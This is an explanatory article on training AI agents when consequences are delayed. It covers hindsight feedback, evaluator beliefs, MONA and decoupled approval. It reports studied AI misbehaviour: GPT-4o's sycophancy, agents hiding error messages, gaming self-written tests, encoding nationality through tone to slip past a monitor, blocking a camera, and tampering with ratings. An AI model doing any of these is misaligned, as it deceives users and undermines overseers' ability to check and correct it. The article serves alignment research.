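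By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was complete about five days after the release began, and the product had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

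OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the buttons from the effects of the other changes, so the case is weaker evidence than the experiments. Measuring long-term satisfaction is only a partial remedy. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may be able to judge that advice a year later, but an investor who follows mediocre advice may never find out what better advice would have earned.

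### Fast outcomes are easier to show

This kind of feedback works better when consequences come quickly. The evaluator judged the file agent's deletion too late to save the contracts, but the training program could already show the evaluator the empty folder. The main difficulty with harm this fast is preventing it. The evaluator had time to step in over the invoice templates but saw no reason to, because slow harm is mainly hard to predict.

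Letting a copied server run on takes care of an hour's delay, but a delay of months usually calls for a simulation, and someone has to decide how far ahead it should run. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see *N* steps of the outcome, whatever happens later can change the difference in value between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose each step is a day, rewards run from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.9. The unseen future can then matter by up to 9 units if the evaluator sees only the first day, 4.3 if they see another week, and 0.38 if they see another thirty days. But the bound shrinks only because discounting makes late rewards count for less. At this setting, a disaster sixty days away counts for 0.2% of its size. If people care about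 the disaster as much on day 60 as on day 1, the evaluator needs to see day 60.

Long chains of events are also harder to simulate. In the shopping experiment, the simulator only had to determine whether the chosen product met the requirement. A simulator would have to include much more to predict the billing failure: the billing program, its hourly schedule, the folder it reads from and what it does when that folder is missing. If a simulator gets each link right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a chain of ten links right 60% of the time and a chain of fourteen less than half the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture such chains, and suggest simulations that adapt to the context as events unfold.

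A simulator can share the chatbot's weaknesses and still remove most of the incentive to mislead. In one test, the researchers replaced the large world model with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the chatbot under training. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate feedback.

That result may not carry over to an agent that acts for itself. A shopping simulator can ignore the chatbot's words because they don't change the television, but a simulator for the file agent needs the agent's commands as input because they cause the outcome. If the agent and simulator come from the same model, and that model tends to leave out scheduled programs, simulations of the next hour will keep missing the billing failure. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a repeated error becomes part of the reward, and training will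 favour actions whose simulated results are better than their real ones. Running the real billing software on a copied server avoids this particular error, which a second judgement from the same model would probably repeat.

### Outcomes that the evaluator never sees

Hindsight helps only with outcomes that the evaluator can see. Lang and colleagues, whose work on agents that hide error messages came up earlier, define two ways training goes wrong when evaluators see only part of what happened. Both involve a comparison with the truly best policy.

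A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it by more, on average, than they overestimate the best policy, and also rate it higher than the best policy. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it by less than they underestimate the best policy, but it performs worse. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. In overjustification, the agent gives up too much performance to prove that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

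Their software example shows both failures. An agent has installed a graphics driver and can either stop there, which is worth 0, or try to install a second package. A failed attempt is worth −5 if the error message appears in the log and −6 if the agent hides it, because the evaluator also dislikes the hiding.

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log, which shows nothing after the driver, hides a failure. They value the log at half of −6, or −3, which is better than −5 for a visible failure. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, although a hidden failure is actually one unit worse than a visible one. This is called deceptive inflation, and it stops only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths, or about 83%.

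A very suspicious evaluator causes a different problem, called overjustification. At 90% suspicion, they value a silent log at −5.4. Suppose the second package installs successfully only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after the driver. Stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator rates lower than a visible failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation anyway, which usually fails and leaves a visible error.

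Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever ordinary RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that evaluators choose consistently according to their beliefs, apart from random noise, so real evaluators could well do worse.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

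If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could interpret a rating of −3 for a silent log as an average over "stopped" and "hid a failure", weighted by the probability the evaluator gave each. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account chose the right one in three. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to determine the right policy.

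Some information about an evaluator's values cannot be recovered from their feedback. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and values the log at 5. The feedback would be the same whether each case was worth 5 or one was worth 0 and the other 10. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all changes to the values of outcomes that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. In some settings there is no ambiguity, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs then lead to only small mistakes about their values. In others, even perfect knowledge of those beliefs does not rule out a harmful policy.

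Writing down a probability for every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing people's beliefs through a smaller number of features that they care about. One example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the approval to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

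In this approach, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across everything they observe, vary in enough independent ways to separate the features. For instance, if an evaluator always believes that a tidy log means safe files, we can't tell from their ratings how much they care about the log and how much about the files. Lang and Forré suggest using large language models to estimate what evaluators believe. Their paper is purely theoretical, so we don't yet know whether such estimates would be good enough.

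### What labellers expect the agent to do next

Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly, understood its environment and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback without any observations, by calculating how well the policy does on average. Real labellers (people who compare behaviour for training) have only a rough idea of what the agent can do.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeller's beliefs about an agent's abilities can affect what it is taught. A labeller might compare two clips of a car driving to the same place, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that will keep driving perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves should go inland. A labeller who prefers the cliff road because they overestimate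 the car may teach a clumsy policy to drive along the edge. Similarly, deleting folders in bulk may be fine for a file agent that always recognises links, but disastrous for one that does not.

The researchers argue that labellers should judge an action by how well the agent will do after training, rather than by how well a perfect agent would do. In a simplified setting with noiseless preferences over single steps, they prove that misjudging the long-run value of an action by δ lowers the trained policy's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, an error of one unit lowers performance by at most ten units.

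They tested the idea with artificial labellers on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agents moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the labellers assumed either the right share or a wrong one. When half the moves were random, agents scored −7.36 on average with labellers who knew this and −8.45 with labellers who expected no random moves. When no moves were random, agents scored 7.92 with labellers who knew this and 3.47 with labellers who expected half the moves to be random. But when 10% of moves were random, agents scored higher with labellers who expected none than with labellers who knew the right share, at 3.11 against 1.47.

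The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving, and all of the driving was legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched nothing. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, and the third group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

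Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers what the current agent does, and repeating this as training goes on. They add that the examples must be representative, because showing only the agent's best moments would manipulate the labellers. This takes much less work than simulating the consequences of every action, since it only requires running the agent a few more times. But labellers learn only about the agent this way, and nobody would have learned about the billing program from it.

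### Waiting for the real outcome

The most direct way to get hindsight is to wait for the outcome. For some tasks, the outcome eventually becomes clear enough that no person has to rate anything.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained language models to forecast events on this basis. A typical question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day would fall within a two-degree range. Every evening at 20:00, the system collected up to 500 questions that were due to be settled the next day. The model searched the web and gave a probability, and the system stored the whole record. At 20:30 the next day it looked up the answers, added a reward to each stored record and updated the model. The reward was

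$$r = -(p - z)^2$$

where *p* is the predicted probability and *z* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. An overconfident forecast therefore has nothing to gain from sounding convincing.

The researchers trained three small models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and the stated probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies. The one-day delay did not impair credit assignment, because the system had stored each forecast with the searches that led to it.

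Forecasting is an easy case in one respect, because predicting the weather does not change it. Even so, about 36% of the questions had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the system dropped them. If events that take longer to settle differ from the rest, the model learns too little about them. The model could also consult prediction markets during its searches, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up the markets' odds.

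Agents can also use settled outcomes without retraining. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents follow several weeks of replayed news and market data. In one task, agents had to send an alert before a prediction market moved, and later prices showed whether each alert had been right. The researchers tried adding a daily summary of past alerts and their results to the agent's memory. They also ran three copies of an agent and accepted each day's alerts only from the copy with the best record so far. Running parallel copies helped when an agent would otherwise have stuck with a poor approach it chose at the start.

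Learning from later events is harder when the agent's own decisions cause them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts language models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days. If deliveries fall short, restaurants gradually order less. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short eventually reduce a customer's orders by two thirds. The buyer can prevent this by covering shortages from local suppliers, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

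Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. A closer analysis of nine models covered 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of those quarters, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to drop, but it protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 69.

Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the outcomes. They restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run and had the model continue from there to the end of the quarter four times. They rewarded each continuation that earned more than the original run, so nobody needed to judge individual purchases. All the continuations shared the same history and later chance events, which meant any difference in profit had to come from decisions made after the restored morning.

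On a business it had not seen in training, the model switched customer protection off 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8 before training. Losses exceeded $10,000 in one quarter out of twelve, down from three. Average profit rose by $1,489 (standard error $1,133), which could be chance, and the business still lost money. The trained model kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model in the main comparison. Every training run started on day 60 or later, so the rewards gave the model no information about how to stock the shelves in the first two months. Bansal and colleagues propose starting some runs as early as day 12.

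## Rewarding each step on approval alone

Bansal and colleagues could reward decisions by their later results because their wholesaler was simulated, and they could run the simulation to the end of the quarter as often as they liked. Another way to deal with slow consequences is approval feedback, in which the evaluator rewards each action for how good it looks in advance and later results don't change the reward.

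### Taking the action an evaluator would rate highest

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 work with video clips, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. The Arbital version of his essay, *Approval directed agents*, describes an evaluator called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, and Arthur can act much faster than Hugh can think.

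Suppose a chess program can give up its queen for an advantage that appears twenty moves later. If its developers reward it for winning, it can learn the sacrifice even if nobody understands it. An approval-directed program learns the sacrifice only if the evaluator can see the point of it. This is a handicap in chess, where the rules define winning exactly, but it can be an advantage in tasks where people can measure success only roughly. For example, if developers rewarded the file agent for an error-free log, it could learn a step that nobody understood, and that step might either prevent errors or stop the log from recording them.

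Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur would likely become careless, whereas an agent with a wrong goal might work against its users and hide it. In the essay, Christiano argues for this but reports no experiments.

Ratings have to reflect what is at stake, because the agent chooses an action without knowing what rating it will get. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 for staying put when the bridge is sound, staying put has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995. That is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur stays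 put. The same applies to a file agent deciding whether to delete a folder that it is 99% sure is rubbish.

### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method for language model agents. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its developers did not want. They were most concerned about multi-step schemes that evaluators don't notice.

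Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a step by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, usually with a discount:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA judges the step by two numbers that are both available without waiting for the rest of the task:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The first, *r*<sup>I</sup>, is the immediate reward for anything the step achieves, and is often zero in the middle of a task. The second, *r*<sup>A</sup>, is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training algorithm makes each step more or less likely according to the sum of that step's two rewards, without passing back any reward from later steps. TAMER also ignored later rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues do so for safety.

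The policy can still learn long plans, because an evaluator can approve of a first step whose benefits come much later. But training doesn't reward it for starting a plan whose first step looks pointless to the evaluator.

One of the paper's test tasks shows the difference. An agent receives a programming problem in plain English and first writes ten tests for the solution, each consisting of an input and the correct output. A language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct. The agent then writes the program, and its reward is mainly the share of its own tests that the program passes. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. With invented scores, no discount and the smaller penalties left out, the choice of tests looks like this:

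| | Varied tests | Ten copies of one easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Value of the tests in ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| Value of the tests in MONA | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the next step easier. MONA favours the varied tests by a small margin, and the later reward of 1.00 doesn't affect the choice.

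### Tests on programs, loans and a camera

For the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at them, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Both training methods used the same rewards.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, agents with ordinary training scored higher than MONA agents on the tests they wrote themselves, but lower on independent tests that the agents never saw.

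In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. A monitor, also a language model, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while income and expenses predicted the right decision 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

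The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The agents with ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either group's summaries. The ordinarily trained agents had learned to convey nationality through tone, writing more doubtful summaries for English applicants than for others with the same income, expenses and job. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, these agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' performance did not change.

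The monitor's penalty mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss coded information, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the coding.

The third task used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera would then detect it and end the attempt. By first blocking the camera with a box, the agent could get both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied the horizon, the number of steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize for. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent did the task as intended. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera. When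 the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. In another version, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

In the 2025 podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the programming agent had not written easy tests anyway. Easy tests can be as correct as hard ones, so rating correctness alone would not discourage them. Lindner answered that the rating model probably also gave higher ratings to thorough tests, although its instructions did not mention thoroughness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA therefore needs either an evaluator who at least slightly prefers the honest first step or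 a model that is unlikely to try the dishonest one. The evaluator does not need to be able to recognise the scheme.

The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and Lindner said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. Another experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, and the agents tried several methods, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but they went back to competing.

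### What can still go wrong within one step

MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the programming task, an agent sometimes wrote honest tests and then a program that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. The researchers limited this by penalising long programs. Flattery is another example, since a single reply can mislead the user and win approval.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent an incentive to influence its present situation and rewards, but not later ones. Present rewards include the evaluator's approval, so the agent still gains by making an action look better than it is. If the file agent labels a folder "temporary files, checked" and deletes it in the same step, an evaluator who believes the label will reward the deletion. MONA also removes only the incentive for longer schemes, so a policy might still carry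 one out by accident or because of habits from earlier training.

The researchers advise developers to use the largest step that evaluators can judge accurately, as long as it is too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. In the interview with Filan, Lindner suggested letting an agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

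An agent may also be able to interfere with the rating itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that could change the feedback on its way from the evaluator. It proposes having the policy choose two actions independently in each situation. The agent carries out one, and the evaluator rates the other, called the query. Training uses only the query's rating.

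Suppose an agent can either gather apples, which deserves a rating of 1, or shake the display that shows the ratings, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the evaluator always rates the action the agent took, shaking appears to earn 10 and gathering 1. Suppose instead that the agent independently chooses which action to take and which to ask the evaluator about, each with even odds. The displayed rating for shaking is then 0 or 10, depending on what the agent did, and averages 5. The displayed rating for gathering is 1 or 11 and averages 6. Gathering now averages 1 more than shaking, which is the true difference.

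The researchers prove that the average update is the same as with honest ratings, provided that interference adds the same amount to every rating in a given situation. They then tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks showed the agent its ratings, so it could change a rating by pushing a block. These are the results for the two policy-gradient versions of approval training, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and for three comparison agents:

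| Training | Attempts with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval with one-step optimisation, and separate queries removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector had worked well on an agent that had not been trained against it. When the researchers used it as a penalty, the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

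A program supplied the approval in these tests, using the value estimates of an agent trained on the true reward. A person would find separate queries harder to answer, because they would have to imagine the effects of an action the agent did not take. The proof also fails if an action specifically raises its own rating. An agent that persuades the evaluator that deleting folders is harmless would raise every later rating of deletion, whether or not the agent had just deleted anything.

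### Marking the working as well as the answer

MONA grew out of research on process supervision, which rewards each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Much of the early work used mathematics, where a faulty argument can still end in the right number. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Jonathan Uesato and others proposed step-by-step rewards in 2022 to encourage sound reasoning on mathematical word problems, and Lightman and others developed the idea further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

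The term has since changed meaning. Lindner told Filan that some researchers originally used it for what MONA now does. By 2025, people training reasoning models usually used it for rewards on individual steps, which the algorithm still added up over the whole solution. Developers often gave a reward only at the end.

Rewarding the final answer makes sense when a program can check it, because a surprising route to the right answer is welcome if the check is sound. The case for judging steps is stronger when nobody can check the result as reliably, or when the steps matter in themselves.

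Combining rewards for each step with rewards for later results can make matters worse. The agents that hid nationality in their summaries had received a reward for each step, including a penalty for bad working, and ordinary training also passed back the later reward for the decision. This favours working that looks acceptable and leads to a high final score. Lindner thought the same could happen to a reasoning model if developers rewarded it for a chain of thought that looked respectable as well as for a correct answer. The model might stop showing the suspicious reasoning but still use it to reach the answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against passing later rewards back through any step that a monitor is grading, unless the developers can tolerate coded reasoning.

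### Whether the evaluator's foresight is a ceiling

In the Arbital essay, Christiano says that the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions depends on whichever is less able, the agent or its evaluator, because the agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both. He therefore accepts part of the objection that such an agent is pointless if it never does anything its evaluator would not have thought of.

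Recognising a good action is often easier than finding one, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the approval for each step equals the result an expert would achieve by taking over immediately afterwards. If the training works perfectly, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because at each step where the expert would miss a better action, the policy takes it. A policy that merely imitated the expert would copy the expert's bad choices. If the approval instead reflected the result of acting optimally after each step, MONA would find the best possible policy, but an evaluator who could supply that approval would hardly need the agent.

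The best-known test case is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have been hard or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure, because Lee did not dismiss the move and thought about it for a long time. Filan added that some openings discovered by programs look bad until one plays on for about ten moves, in a game of about 200. An evaluator who could look ten moves ahead might approve of them.

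Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that the program could become clearly superhuman, though it would miss some exceptional moves. He compared this to supervising research, where he often recognises an excellent proposal that he would not have thought of himself. The comparison suggests that a system trained this way can outperform its evaluator, but gives no estimate of by how much.

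Christiano would raise the ceiling by giving Hugh more time, more computing power and assistants, and by having him judge smaller decisions. With a chess program, Hugh could rate its choices of which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. He might easily understand each choice, even if thousands of them led to a move he could not explain.

The lost performance matters most when the measured result is trustworthy, as in Go. In the programming task, where the measured result was unreliable, the MONA agents did better on the independent tests. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for more capable agents whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

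### How selection by results can return

Results can still influence the reward when an evaluator approves an action without waiting for its outcome, because the evaluator may rely on the results of past actions. Suppose the file agent sometimes switches off a program's error reports before moving its files. An evaluator looks through past jobs, sees that those with this step usually ended with cleaner logs, and approves the step next time without knowing why the logs were cleaner. The agent gets no reward for the outcome of the current job, but it learns to hide errors much as if its developers had rewarded clean logs.

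Developers could tell evaluators to approve only what they understand. This would rule out useful actions, because much skilled work relies on methods that people trust for their track record but cannot fully explain. An agent that had learned from many examples that a step works could not use that knowledge until the evaluator understood it too, whereas a competitor trained on results could. The instruction is also hard to follow, since every action has some consequences that the evaluator does not understand.

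Evaluators who did the work themselves could also learn from a misleading log, but a person tries few methods and usually has a reason for each. Training tries a great many variations and repeats the ones that score well, so it is much more likely to find one that keeps errors out of the log without preventing them. Approval based on past success is safer if the agent could not have influenced the record of that success. For the file agent, evaluators might count customers' complaints instead of errors in the log.

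In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues showed that optimising one step at a time gave no protection once the approval itself measured the outcome. They gave each summary to a separate model that did not change during training, let it make the decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step at a time, but it learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary because the other model reacted to the tone.

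The researchers rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, evaluators predict how they would finish the task themselves after this step. In a less restrictive kind, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases, evaluators estimate how useful the step is if the agent continues. Forecasts from a prediction market carry more risk, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the reason. Simulations are riskier still, and approval based on the full real outcome is ordinary reinforcement learning.

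This conflicts with the advice of Liang and colleagues, who show evaluators simulated outcomes so that a chatbot cannot mislead them about a purchase. Their method addresses deception within a single conversation. MONA does not, but it addresses schemes that span many steps, which hindsight feedback can reward. Their method is more useful for an adviser whose work ends with its answer, and MONA for an agent that can influence its own later evaluation.

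Even an outcome that the evaluator only imagines can mislead them. Filan described an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The evaluator approves because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realising that it will sell because it is effective propaganda. Filan pointed out that an evaluator who foresees neither the sales nor the propaganda gives no extra approval, and one who foresees both can object, so the danger is that the evaluator foresees only the sales. Lindner thought this unlikely in a person who thinks the plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. It could also happen if the agent hands the work to another program and the evaluator checks only the goal that the program receives.

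### What approval offers when actions are fast

Training on approval doesn't have to wait for an action's consequences. If the evaluator approves of moving the invoice templates, training can use that approval immediately, even though it is mistaken because the move makes billing runs fail. MONA would not correct this mistake, since it was an oversight and not a scheme. Training on outcomes could correct it after enough failed billing runs, but training on approval would keep rewarding the move until somebody told the evaluator about the billing program.

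Judging an action still takes as long as before, so people can rate only a small share of the file agent's actions. In his essay, Christiano imagines Hugh thinking in depth about each of billions of decisions per second. In practice, a model has to predict Hugh's ratings from the few he gives.

Uesato and colleagues point out, however, that with separate queries the evaluator can give the ratings later, because they do not concern the action the agent is carrying out. The file agent could save one query for every 120 actions, and one person could rate the day's 240 queries while the agent kept working. Training could also use slow and expensive judgements, such as a research team's report on a single step. It is still unclear how many ratings the policy needs. The agents in the apple experiments took about 100 million steps in eight hours of training. At three seconds per rating, people would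 have needed about 83,000 hours to rate a query at each step.

Developers can save evaluators' time by treating several actions as one step, such as the 15 actions in a 45-second turn. The evaluator then gives one verdict instead of 15, but has more to check for each verdict, and the agent has more actions in which to complete a scheme within a single step. Smaller steps have the opposite effects, but they stop helping when a single command can do the harm, as the deletion of "export_tmp" did. Approval training can only make the agent less likely to give such a command.

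## Mistakes that do their harm before training can correct them

An agent trained on approval will still meet situations that no evaluator has judged, and will act badly in some of them. Developers can then collect judgements of the new behaviour and retrain the agent. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the agent can do in the meantime. In 2021 Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one in which people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

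### Why training can take care of cheap mistakes

Christiano argues from the assumption that no single decision matters much. Feedback keeps arriving while people use the system, so the training data always include the situations the system currently faces, and retraining adapts it to them. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but each bad decision does little harm, so the total harm during the adjustment is small.

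If this is right, developers can release a system without foreseeing every tricky situation, as long as the training signal is right about the situations that come up. They can put off the harder problem of making the system behave well the first time a new situation arises.

The model that suggests code in Cursor's editor is close to this ideal. A bad suggestion distracts the user for a moment. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. At 400 million requests a day, the model handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time, but even hundreds of thousands of bad suggestions would mostly be a nuisance. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

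Low stakes alone do not make a system safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand the steps, things can still get steadily worse. The definition of low stakes excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, because retraining would then no longer correct them.

### The regret bound behind the argument

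Regret here means how much worse the system does in total than an aligned system, one that does what its developers want, would have done. Christiano's target, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also use, is a regret of at most the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

*T* is the total number of decisions. The latency *k* is the correction time, measured in decisions. Developers can train on everything up to decision *t* before the system makes decision *t* + *k*. The stakes *ρ* are the most that any one decision can change the overall outcome, assuming every later decision is good.

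That last assumption lets Christiano add up the damage without counting anything twice. The regret from a bad decision is how much worse the future is than it would have been after a good one, assuming all later decisions are good in both cases. Total regret is the sum of these amounts. If a decision does damage that lasts ten years, all of that damage counts at the moment of the decision, so irreversible harm makes *ρ* large.

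The bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions. After 100 times as many decisions, it is only 10 times as high, so the average regret it allows per decision is a tenth of what it was.

This assumes a perfect training signal. Buhl and colleagues add a second term for a flawed signal, *ρε′T*, where *ε′* is the share of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after successful training. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and retraining more often does not reduce it. The mistaken approval of moving the invoice templates is an error of this kind.

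### What nobody has proved about neural networks

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network a little in the direction that reduces its error. Mathematicians can prove a regret bound of this kind if the error is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so every way down leads to the bottom. A neural network's error has many separate low points, so the proof does not apply.

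Christiano accepts this but expects something similar to hold. If training gets stuck at a poor solution, that should hurt an aligned system about as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best system training can find. He also thought the experiments he knew of fitted the theory. But a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to compare it with the staff or software it would otherwise use.

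There is also evidence that retraining can become less effective over time. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reported that networks trained on thousands of image tasks in a row can lose much of their ability to learn new ones. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), Liu and Mou suspected that the tests exaggerated the problem because each new task abruptly replaced the last, for instance by giving every image a new random label. When they blended each task gradually into the next, in two image tasks and two text tasks, the networks stayed able to learn for much longer.

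Liu and Mou's explanation is that a small change moves the local minimum of the network's error only slightly, so the network can follow it, while a sudden change may leave the network in a poor local minimum. This supports Christiano's argument when the world changes slowly, as when a word takes on a new meaning, but less so when the change is abrupt, as when a company moves its file agent to an unfamiliar server overnight. Liu and Mou suggest smoothing such a jump by mixing old and new data in changing proportions, but this could also make correction take longer.

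### A thousand decisions an hour

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and a change introduces a new fault into 1% of them. It takes 48 hours to notice the fault, collect judgements and release a retrained system. By then the system has made 48,000 decisions, about 480 of them faulty. The table shows the total loss for this correction time and two shorter ones.

| Cost of each fault | Correction after 48 hours | Correction after 5 hours | Correction after the first fault |
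|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $480 | $50 | $1 |
| $1 million | $480 million | $50 million | $1 million |

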